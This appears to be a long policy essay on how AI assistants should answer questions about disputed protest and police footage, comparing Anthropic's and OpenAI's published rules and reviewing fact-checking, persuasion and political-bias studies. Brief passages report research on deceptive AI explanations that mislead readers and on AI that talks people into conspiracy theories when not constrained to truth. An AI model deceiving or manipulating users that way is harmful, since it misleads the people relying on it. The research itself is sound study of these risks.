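An assistant that holds both sides to the same standard still has to decide how much to conclude. It could decline to answer while an event is disputed, describe the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user, or adjudicate by saying what the evidence supports on each question. If someone asks whether Renee Good ran over Jonathan Ross, an assistant that declines would say that the shooting is under investigation. One that only describes would say that the car moved forward, that Ross fired, and that federal officials and Good's family disagree about the rest. One that adjudicates would say that she did not run him over, because he stayed on his feet. It would add that the footage doesn't clearly show whether the car touched him, and that no court has ruled on the shooting.

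### Declining while the event is disputed

The first reason to decline is that assistants have been least accurate on new footage. A wrong answer may reach many people and accuse someone they can identify. An inquiry will later have evidence that the assistant lacks, so the assistant should wait if waiting would do little harm.

An assistant should decide whether to give a verdict by looking at the evidence, even if people are still arguing. A dispute is a poor sign that a question is open, because anyone can start one. If a dispute were enough to rule out a verdict, an official caught on a genuine recording could prevent one just by calling the recording a deepfake.

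Waiting can also do serious harm. There is still no official finding on Good's death, and partisans may reject one when it comes. Meanwhile, strangers accused innocent men based on AI-generated faces. An assistant that refused every question about the shooting would not have helped those men, even though it could have explained on the first day that software can't recover a face hidden by a mask.

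One argument for silence is that the assistant is responsible for a false answer, while other people are responsible for rumours. Anthropic's rules for Claude make a similar distinction, treating direct harms as generally worse than harms that come about through other people's free choices. That is a reason for extra caution before accusing anyone, but not for withholding a well-supported answer that would clear someone. How much silence contributes to rumours is uncertain, since a user who gets no answer may turn to a careful newspaper instead.

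### Leaving the conclusion to the user

Someone could accept all this and still object to verdicts because people have a right to form their own political judgements, and one model used by millions could push them all the same way. If the assistant only sets out the evidence, users can draw their own conclusions.

The concern about scale is reasonable. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, public policy or social issues. That figure includes uses like following the news and researching policy, so the share about disputed footage must be smaller.

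When many people use the same assistant, the main effect is on how errors are distributed. Suppose a million people ask about each of many clips, and any source they might use is wrong 5% of the time. If they use a thousand independent sources, about 50,000 people will be misled about each clip. If they all use one model that gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 50,000, but all million will be misled about one clip in 20 and nobody about the rest, and they can't discover the mistake by comparing answers. This is a good reason to give people evidence they can check elsewhere, but a weak reason to describe a clip instead of giving a verdict, because a wrong description would reach the same million people.

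The autonomy argument for withholding a verdict is strongest on questions of value, such as whether protesters should block a road, which is partly a matter of opinion. Whether one of them punched an officer is a question of fact. Someone who asks about the punch has already chosen to consult the assistant, so withholding a clear answer does little for their independence. If the assistant only lists the evidence, they may also draw the wrong conclusion, even when the list is accurate. Readers in Koehler's study underestimated how much economists agreed even when they were shown the percentages.

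In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's rules for its model, Askell and Carlsmith write that relying on AI can be healthy, like relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that people's trust depends on how reliable the source is. Users can judge that only if the assistant gives them the evidence along with its conclusion. An assistant should describe a dispute without giving a verdict when the disagreement is moral or when the evidence on a factual question is evenly divided.

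### Answering question by question

The case for giving a verdict depends on four claims: that the questions in a dispute can be separated, that evidence sometimes settles one before the others, that the assistant can tell when it has, and that a user who asks should get the answer. The shooting of Good supports the first two, since the footage settled whether Ross was run over long before anyone could settle legal blame.

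The weak point in giving verdicts is the assistant's ability to separate what a recording shows from what it has inferred, since Zhang and colleagues found that models often state their inferences from a clip as fact. But an assistant that only describes footage needs the same ability. Only declining to answer avoids the problem, but it also gives up the answers the assistant would have got right.

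Users may also mistake a finding about movement for a verdict on blame. They could take "he stayed on his feet" to mean "he is guilty of murder". The assistant can reduce that risk by saying which questions remain open, though some users will ignore this caveat.

The best general policy is therefore to judge each question separately. This keeps the useful part of declining to give a verdict, because the right verdict may be that nobody can answer a question yet.

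### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish rules that bear on this choice. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which dates from January, mostly explains values and asks Claude to use judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains more specific rules, with examples of good and bad answers. The table compares the constitution with the October 2025 edition of the Spec:

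| Matter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Official accounts | Calibrated confidence, even against government bodies | Evidence from "reliable sources" |
| Vague answers | "Epistemic cowardice" if the aim is to avoid controversy or placate people | "False neutrality" if there is no valid opposing view |
| Refusals | Never "an automatically safe choice" | Refusing to discuss a polarising event is "itself a form of agenda" |
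| Presenting several views | Where empirical or moral consensus is lacking | In proportion to each view's acceptance and evidence |
| Autonomy | Help people reason, but still say that some things are false | No steering, including by selective emphasis |
| Expressing doubt | No more or less confidence than the model has | Conversational wording, with no percentages unless someone asks |

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises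 as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

Both sets of rules discourage refusing to answer merely because a subject is controversial, and favour clear answers to settled factual questions. OpenAI claims that a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". That is too sweeping for a clip that appeared ten minutes ago, because there may be no established account to endorse. It is more plausible when the police have issued a statement and the assistant refuses to discuss it.

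Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's rules settle what an assistant should do about new video. Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Read literally, that covers every contested clip, because people disagree about the facts. Yet a calibrated model may have strong evidence for one account within hours. The instruction is compatible with calibration if "consensus" means agreement among people who have examined the evidence. OpenAI's rule has a similar problem, because a false caption can be widely accepted when almost no evidence supports it.

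The phrase "reliable sources" is also little help when the police are a party to the dispute. Anthropic's passage on official bodies is clearer. It allows Claude to disagree with a police statement that the footage contradicts, but it doesn't encourage automatic distrust, because doubt should also be proportionate to the evidence.

OpenAI's default of avoiding percentages conflicts with the evidence that readers understand probability words better with numbers beside them. Users can override the default by asking for numbers, but most won't know they can.

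OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. How sure a model should be before it answers also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which the ranking doesn't specify. If the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −1 and −3 points, and an answer has a probability p of being right, then a hedged answer scores 0.6p − (1 − p) on average and a confident one scores p − 3(1 − p). With these values, a hedged answer scores better than no answer when p is above 62.5%, and a confident answer scores better than a hedged one when p is above about 83%.

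If a mistake would accuse an identifiable person, the penalty for a wrong answer might be ten times as large. A hedged answer would then score better than silence only if the assistant were more than about 94% sure, and a confident answer would score better than a hedged one only above 98%. The point values are invented, but they show why the same evidence could be enough to say how a man fell but not who pushed him.

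Businesses that build on these models can change some defaults. Anthropic lets them turn off balanced perspectives, such as for debate practice, but they can't have Claude give false information that could deceive users. A campaign group's chatbot could argue the protesters' case, but it wouldn't be allowed to tell users that a filmed push never happened. The published rules are also partly goals. OpenAI calls the Spec a target for its models' behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

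### One clip, three answers

In a hypothetical 14-second phone video from a protest outside a city hall, a police officer and a man in a yellow jacket push each other, and the officer falls. Just before the fall, a banner hides the man's hands. The video's caption is "Thug attacks cop", and a user asks an assistant what really happened. The assistant can examine every frame and search the web.

Within the first hour, this is the only recording, and a good answer might be:

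| Sentence | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "An officer and a man in a yellow jacket push each other, then the officer falls backwards." | It reports the visible movements. "Attacks" would imply that the man started it. |
| "I can't tell why he fell, because a banner hides the man's hands just before." | It answers the main question and gives a reason that the user can check by pausing the clip. |
| "They are already pushing when the clip begins, so it doesn't show who started it." | The caption depends on this missing part. |
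| "It is likely (55–80%) that this is tonight's protest, because the buildings match and I found no earlier copy on X or YouTube." | It keeps the setting separate from the fall. The range allows for an older copy that the search missed. |
| "This is as of 7:40 p.m., and another angle could show why he fell." | The answer will soon be out of date. |

At this stage, the evidence settles so little that describing and adjudicating lead to almost the same answer. Declining to answer would still be worse, because the user wouldn't learn that the clip doesn't support its caption.

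By the second afternoon, three more recordings have appeared, all filmed from the protesters' side of the police line. Two cover the 40 seconds before the fall and show the man's hands throughout. The police have stated that he punched the officer. The assistant could now say much more:

| Sentence | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "The man pushed the officer in the chest, and the officer stepped back and fell." | Two clear recordings show it, so hedging would understate the evidence. |
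| "The push very likely caused the fall (80–95%)." | Cause is an inference. The officer could have tripped, and nobody filmed his feet. |
| "The police say the man punched him, but that is very unlikely (5–20%), because two recordings show his hands throughout and neither shows a punch." | It includes the official account and explains why the footage outweighs it. |
| "The officer pushed first, after ordering the crowd back." | The protesters' supporters rely on the push and the police rely on the order, so leaving out either could mislead. |
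| "Nobody has ruled on whether either man broke the law." | It stops readers from taking the order of the pushes as a legal verdict. |
| "This is as of 4 p.m. on the second day, and body-camera footage could change it." | It names the most useful missing evidence. |

An assistant that only described the evidence might list the recordings and the police statement without saying that the recordings contradict the statement. Many users wouldn't work that out themselves.

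Seven months later, an independent inquiry publishes its report along with another officer's body-camera footage. That footage shows a riot shield lying behind the officer who fell. The user returns to the same conversation and asks again:

| Sentence | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "The man pushed the officer, who stepped back, tripped over a dropped riot shield and fell." | The new footage shows what all four earlier cameras missed. |
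| "My second-day answer left out the shield and gave the push too much weight." | The user may still be relying on the old answer. |
| "The inquiry found no punch, and the police have withdrawn that claim." | It settles a claim that the user may have seen repeated. |
| "The inquiry found the officer's first push lawful, but a court could still disagree." | It attributes the legal finding to the body that made it. |
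| "It made no finding on whether the man meant to make him fall, and the recordings can't settle that." | His intent is still unknown. |

The second-day mistake would have been hard to avoid. All four cameras were on the same side of the police line, so they shared a blind spot. Even well-calibrated claims made with 80–95% confidence should sometimes be wrong. If the inquiry had kept the body-camera footage secret, the assistant should still have reported the inquiry's finding about the shield, but with less confidence.

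### One-word answers and public replies

Some users demand a one-word answer. If they ask "Did he knock the officer down?", an honest answer would be "unclear" in the first hour, "probably" on the second day and "partly" after the inquiry. If they ask "Is he guilty?", the answer is "undecided" until a court rules.

OpenAI's Spec includes an example in which a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model jokingly flips an imaginary coin. This is harmless if the user understands that it's a joke about a matter of opinion. But if the user asked what happened in a video, the coin flip would produce an invented finding that the user could mistake for a real one.

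Sometimes no one-word answer is honest. If a user asks "did the thug attack him, yes or no?", answering either way accepts the label "thug". Anthropic's rules forbid creating a false impression through "technically true statements", so the assistant should break the one-word limit and explain the problem in a sentence.

A public reply needs more care because strangers may see it without the conversation around it, as happened with ChatGPT's answer about Good. Most of Grok's replies reach few people, but the assistant can't predict which one will spread. It should put the time and the main limitation in the same sentence as the finding, so a cropped screenshot is more likely to include them. For the invented clip, it could write, "As of 7:40 p.m., this video doesn't show who started the pushing or why the officer fell." If better evidence appears, the company could have the assistant post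 a correction under its reply.

### Naming people

The user might next ask who the man in the yellow jacket is. Guessing from his face would be reckless. Suppose a face-search tool wrongly matches one person in 10,000, and someone uses it to search photographs of 500,000 local people. It would return about 50 wrong people, plus the right one if his photograph is there, so any one match would have about a 2% chance of being correct.

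Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a full rule for this case. Anthropic lists defamation and facial recognition among the subjects that need particular care. OpenAI warns about errors that involve "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" and spread through social media.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, because its answers are "more like policies than individual choices". Most people who ask for the man's name may only be curious, but a few could threaten him or his family. Curiosity is a weak reason to take that risk, so the assistant should decline to identify him.

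An assistant can still name someone whom official records or careful reporting have identified, if the name matters to the question. Ross meets this standard because news organisations have named him and he is a defendant in a public lawsuit. The assistant should say that Ross shot Good, not that he murdered her.

One drawback is that this protects officers whose employers hide their names, but the assistant doesn't need to wait for the police to confirm a name. Journalists can interview witnesses, compare records and give the officer a chance to respond, and the assistant can cite their work. If the officer's badge number is legible in the clip, the assistant can also read it out and explain how to file a complaint. An officer on duty has a public role that a private protester lacks, so treating the two differently is fair if the assistant would do the same for a protest by the other side.

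Refusing to discuss names can also harm someone who has been wrongly accused. If a user asks whether a rumour has identified the right man and the assistant has found no reliable evidence for the rumour, it should say so. If good evidence places him elsewhere, it should say that too. In a public reply, it can do this without repeating his name.

### When the user says the assistant is biased

On the second day, a user who supports the police might insist that the assistant is covering up the punch. Under OpenAI's rules against sycophancy, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic's phrase "epistemic cowardice" covers deliberately vague answers meant to placate people. If the evidence had not changed, retreating to "accounts differ" would break both companies' rules.

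The assistant should still check whether the complaint contains evidence. If the user would be just as angry whether the answer was right or wrong, the anger isn't evidence about the clip. But if the user points to a particular frame, or to a recording the assistant hasn't examined, the assistant should look again and change its answer if the evidence warrants it. It should do the same for a protester who accuses it of covering up for the police.

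The assistant also shouldn't claim to be unbiased, because a single conversation can't establish that. It can give the user links to the two clear recordings, with the times when the man's hands are visible, and ask where the punch is supposed to be.

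## Whether AI fact-checks change beliefs

In most experiments, AI fact-checks have changed people's minds about headlines and written claims, and wrong checks have often done so too. But even an accurate answer that the assistant stands by can leave the user's belief unchanged. No published experiment appears to have tested the usual case with disputed video, where someone watches a clip and then reads an assistant's account of it.

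Researchers measure four outcomes. *Belief* is how likely someone thinks a claim is to be true. *Discernment* is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, often calculated as average belief in true claims minus average belief in false ones. *Sharing* is whether someone passes a claim on, and *trust in the checker* is whether they consider the assistant reliable.

A fact-check can reduce belief in falsehoods without improving discernment, the ability to tell true from false. Suppose an assistant's checks lower belief in false headlines from 50% to 30%, but also lower belief in true headlines from 70% to 50%. The gap between the two is still 20 points, so discernment hasn't improved. The checks would look successful in an experiment that used only false headlines. If the same thing happened with footage, fewer people would be fooled by old clips, but more would reject genuine recordings.

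### Checks on headlines

In a survey experiment for *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues tested AI fact-checks on 1,592 Americans. The checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers named the model, responses divided along party lines for Grok's checks but not for Perplexity's.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested two deliberately partisan chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1 with web search and had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. One was instructed to reflect left-wing principles and could search only left-leaning news outlets, and the other was its right-wing equivalent. Across two experiments, 705 American adults rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale, then asked a chatbot about each headline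 and rated it again. The 412 people in the first experiment used both chatbots, and the 293 in the second chose one.

The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
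| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts helped both liberals and conservatives, and a chatbot's politics made little difference. The one clear exception was in the first experiment, where trust in true headlines far from a participant's own politics rose less if the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-wing chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. With that choice, many people would rarely see fact-checks from a chatbot on the other side.

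Participants rated the headlines right after the conversations, so the ratings can't show how long the changes lasted. The study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### Wrong and inconclusive checks

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. Leaving out "unverifiable" verdicts, the first experiment's figures imply that a chatbot must be right about 51% of the time on true headlines, and about 37% of the time on false ones, to do more good than harm. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, well above both thresholds. An assistant judging new footage might fall short, since chatbots failed to recognise most of the AI-generated videos in NewsGuard's test once the logo was removed.

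The "unverifiable" verdicts matter because "I can't tell" is often the honest answer about a new clip. In the first experiment, that verdict made people trust true headlines noticeably less, but in the second it made them trust those headlines slightly more. The chatbots gave this verdict on few true headlines, so chance could explain much of the reversal. Until this is settled, an assistant should assume that users may take "I can't verify this" as a hint that a clip is fake. It can reduce that risk by adding that new, genuine footage often has no other source yet.

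A bad fact-check can mislead people even if it gives reasons. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), deceptive AI explanations made people's judgements of headlines 14 percentage points less accurate than no feedback.

### Two early results that seem to conflict

DeVerna and colleagues' *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024) first showed the danger of inaccurate checks. The researchers recruited 2,159 Americans and used 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw each headline with a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. The model identified 90% of the false headlines as false. But *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that the model gave an uncertain verdict on 65% of the true headlines and called 20% false, so it confirmed only 15%.

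ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, or the accuracy of what they were willing to share. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines for which it gave an uncertain verdict. Fact-checks written by humans improved both people's judgment of headlines and the accuracy of what they were willing to share.

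Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. In their study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Nieman Lab reports that belief in that theory fell by 20% on average and that the effect was just as strong two months later.

The most important difference between the studies is probably how accurate the AI was. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated 99.2% of them true, according to Government Technology. People have rebutted well-known conspiracy theories for years, so a model has far more text to learn from about them than about a single news headline.

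Figures from He and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts had moved people as much as the chatbots' verdicts did in the first experiment, and that it gave an unsure verdict on the false headlines it missed rather than calling them true. People would have trusted both kinds of headline less, with trust falling by about 0.46 points for true ones and 0.75 for false ones. The gap between the two would have grown by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.7 for a checker that was always right.

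The studies also measured different outcomes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured belief in conspiracy theories, so their main result can't show whether people also became more sceptical of true claims. DeVerna and colleagues could detect that harm because they included true headlines.

A third difference is that one study used conversations and the other used ready-made checks. Conversation may help, but the human-written checks worked without it. Evidence seems to matter more than the AI's manner. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up in which the conversations stopped working when the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. The NZ Herald reports that in another follow-up, the AI corrected people "without the niceties" and did just as well.

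### Recent events and elections

Commentators on the conspiracy study doubted that it would extend to new theories, which a model has little information about. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test of this run in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The 789 participants included Democrats who thought the attempt was faked and Republicans who thought it was an inside job. Some had a five-turn conversation with an AI about their theory. Others discussed an unrelated topic with it or read a fact sheet about the shooting.

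The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other conditions. If beliefs followed a bell curve, there would be about a 61% chance that a randomly chosen person who had the conversation held a weaker conspiracy belief than one who didn't. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the AI about the first were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new one. The effect may have carried over because the AI had encouraged caution and critical thinking as well as giving facts.

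This is encouraging for breaking news, but a viral clip can spread widely in less than a few days. The August 2026 version of the study adds the killing of Charlie Kirk, and its materials include a fact-checked summary of the case based on outlets such as the BBC and the Associated Press. Someone who asks an assistant about a clip ten minutes after an event can't rely on such a summary.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who had for years endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Discussing those claims with an AI reduced their confidence in them more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong did. Tailoring the arguments to a person's values worked no better than tailoring them to the claim.

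Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested corrections in a setting closer to social media. Between October and December 2024, 1,265 people rated political statements on topics such as immigration and inflation, then saw three replies and could change their ratings. Some participants saw replies only from other people, while others saw one reply from a bot that adapted its sources and style to the reader.

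On a five-point scale, people who saw the bot's reply moved 0.35 points toward the truth and the rest moved 0.10, a difference of about half a standard deviation. One table in the paper swaps the two groups, but the text and figures consistently show a larger shift among people who saw the bot's reply. The researchers had told the bot whether each statement was true, so the result shows how well it could persuade people when it was right. They didn't test a bot that gave everyone the same message, so personalisation may have added nothing.

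Proma and colleagues also report that people with a bot went on to follow more accurate users. Part of this difference may come from how they measured it. To make the comparison fair, they left out the most accurate account each person followed. If someone followed the bot, this removed the bot and kept all the human accounts. If not, it removed the most accurate human account, which made the rest look less accurate.

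### Whether people learn to judge for themselves

Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month to test whether AI help makes people better at telling real news from fake after the help ends. In three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. With the AI, their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. People who began with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations.

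Their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. The researchers suggest that people came to depend on the AI. But the study had no comparison group without the AI, and people may have grown tired of the task. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which chance could explain. The study is therefore good evidence that people didn't learn to spot fakes from these conversations, and weaker evidence that the AI made them worse at it.

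The researchers had also removed in advance the six items the AI got wrong, so the 21-point gain reflects an assistant that is nearly always right.

### Sharing

People can stop believing a claim and still share it, or react to it without believing it. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed 1,450 Republicans an imitation social media feed containing posts that endorsed real statements by Trump, most of them false. Labels that added context reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. AI labels worked best, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect.

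This is a small change. Hegemann also counted comments and reactions as engagement, along with reposts, so someone who commented "this is false" would count as engaging with misinformation. She notes that in a 2020 study, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Attitudes to AI may have changed since then, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The evidence for an effect on what people write is stronger. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to write mock posts after discussing a conspiracy theory with an AI. The AI had a large positive effect on the posts when it argued against the theory, but hardly changed them when it argued for the theory, even though people's beliefs did change. People may hesitate to publicly promote a theory they have only just started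 to believe.

### Trust in the checker

Experiments have had conflicting results on which political group listens to AI. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments, publicised in April 2026, with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

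Those experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They were also small for comparing political groups in two countries, averaging fewer than 100 people per group in each country. Hegemann's more recent results suggest that Republicans may now prefer AI checks to human ones, but she measured engagement and did not include Democrats. Neither study supports designing a different fact-check for each party.

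An assistant's reputation for bias may matter more than its actual bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. The conversations changed people's minds less when they had read that the model was biased against their party. This could explain why naming Grok divided people while He and colleagues' partisan chatbots did not. Most Americans who follow politics know who owns Grok, but nobody had heard of the experimental chatbots. Politicians who call an assistant biased may therefore weaken its corrections even if the accusation is false.

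People can also trust a checker for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people put more trust in chatbots that were more conversational, even when their information was "ridiculously wrong". A verification tool made users more sceptical. For *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had Americans check climate claims with ChatGPT. How credible they found the answers depended mainly on their own views and background. People who already accepted the scientific consensus found the answers more credible, as did younger people and those familiar with ChatGPT.

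### How far AI can move people

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.

AI can also persuade people of false claims. In four experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower average belief, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory. However, arguing against the theory produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction reversed the harm. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

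Persuasion is much weaker when it is occasional and covert. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

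That experiment measured opinions about a policy, which may respond differently from beliefs about a fact. Still, it suggests that a slight slant in everyday answers is less dangerous than a direct, confident answer to a direct question. Someone who asks what a video shows is asking for that second kind of answer.

### Disputed footage

The experiments on headlines and conspiracy theories probably apply best to questions about a clip's authenticity or setting. Someone watching a video of a fire can't tell from the flames that it was filmed in another country. A link to the older upload gives them evidence they didn't have, as counterevidence did in the conspiracy conversations. Rani and colleagues' participants also accepted corrections about news with pictures, so an image doesn't make correction impossible.

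Questions about what a video shows are harder. Participants in the headline experiments knew they hadn't witnessed the event, but someone who has watched a clip may feel that they have. If an assistant then says the car never touched the officer, it contradicts what they think they saw. They can conclude that they were wrong or that the assistant is unreliable, and their political loyalties may already have shaped what they saw.

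Greater initial confidence would weaken the effect even in a rational viewer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant says there was no contact, and that it is four times as likely to say so when that is true as when it is false. Someone who had been 60% sure of contact should drop to 27% and change their mind. Someone who had watched the clip and was 90% sure should drop only to 69%, and would still think there was contact.

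A first impression can also persist after the viewer accepts a correction, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. Rani and colleagues cite research suggesting that replacing the false account with a coherent alternative helps. For example, viewers told only that a man wasn't punched may wonder why he fell, which "he tripped over a shield" would explain.

Watching the video first could also make a correction more convincing, because the viewer can go back and check it. If an assistant gives the exact second at which a man's hands are visible, the user can test the claim in a way that a headline doesn't allow. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

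The closest experiments don't test whether AI fact-checks change beliefs about what a video shows. The AI conversations about the Trump shooting and the Kirk killing dealt with conspiracy theories rather than what a clip showed, though both events were filmed. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) uses video for its corrections, but the false claims it corrects are written.

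### Grok and Community Notes

AI fact-checks could also affect beliefs by replacing other corrections. Zhou and Hou found that Community Notes activity fell below its earlier trend once Grok arrived. Under their method, though, any break in the trend counts as an effect of Grok, whatever caused it. In the three months before Grok's arrival, the US presidency changed hands and Meta announced that it would adopt user-written notes. Either event could have temporarily raised interest in Community Notes.

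Indicator reports that Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in the number of notes people proposed. They suspect that AI fact-checks replace notes more than they complement them, but say their data don't establish the cause. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that X attaches only about 10% of notes to posts. Even without Grok, volunteers could easily tire of writing notes that almost nobody sees.

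AI now writes many of the notes as well. Automated contributors wrote about 11% of the notes that X displayed in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight of them wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. In *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, one AI system wrote 1,614 notes in three months, while people wrote 1,332 on the same posts. The number of notes on X therefore no longer shows how many volunteers are still taking part.

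If Grok is driving volunteers away, the public loses corrections that everyone who sees a post can read. Only false posts would lose corrections, though, because X never displayed notes confirming that a clip was genuine.

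## Testing and training the behaviour

People often believe an AI fact-check even when it is wrong, so a company needs to test how its assistant handles disputed footage before the public relies on it. Existing tests cover only parts of the task. Political bias tests compare how a model treats the two sides but mostly don't check its facts, and video fact-checking tests don't vary the user's politics.

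### Tests of political bias

Anthropic uses *paired prompts*, which are two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for even-handedness, which here means similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) adds scores for two newer models:

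| Model | Date of scores | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |

Anthropic treats the four highest November scores as roughly equal, but a good score may not last. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's public set of pairs on Grok 4.3, which scored 53%, compared with Grok 4's 96%. Different settings could explain some of the drop.

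OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic is asked about in five wordings: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side unfairly, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

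OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could show bias.

A model could do well on either test and still misjudge footage. If it told users on both sides that the Glasgow fire happened in Tel Aviv, and its answers were equally detailed and free of opinion, it would lose few points on either test. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, which an assistant often needs to identify a clip. Anthropic's measure of opposing views could even reward the false balance that can come from adding the other side's view to a settled finding.

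Models may also be less even-handed when they lack information, as they usually do just after an event. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models relay political information about German and Dutch parties. In the baseline condition, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%, but the differences between parties grew when information was missing or contradictory. With information missing, the Chinese model Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing German party, than on the others. Most of the differences came from poor calibration and unfaithful use of sources, and partisan language contributed little, so an assistant could treat the parties unequally while sounding neutral.

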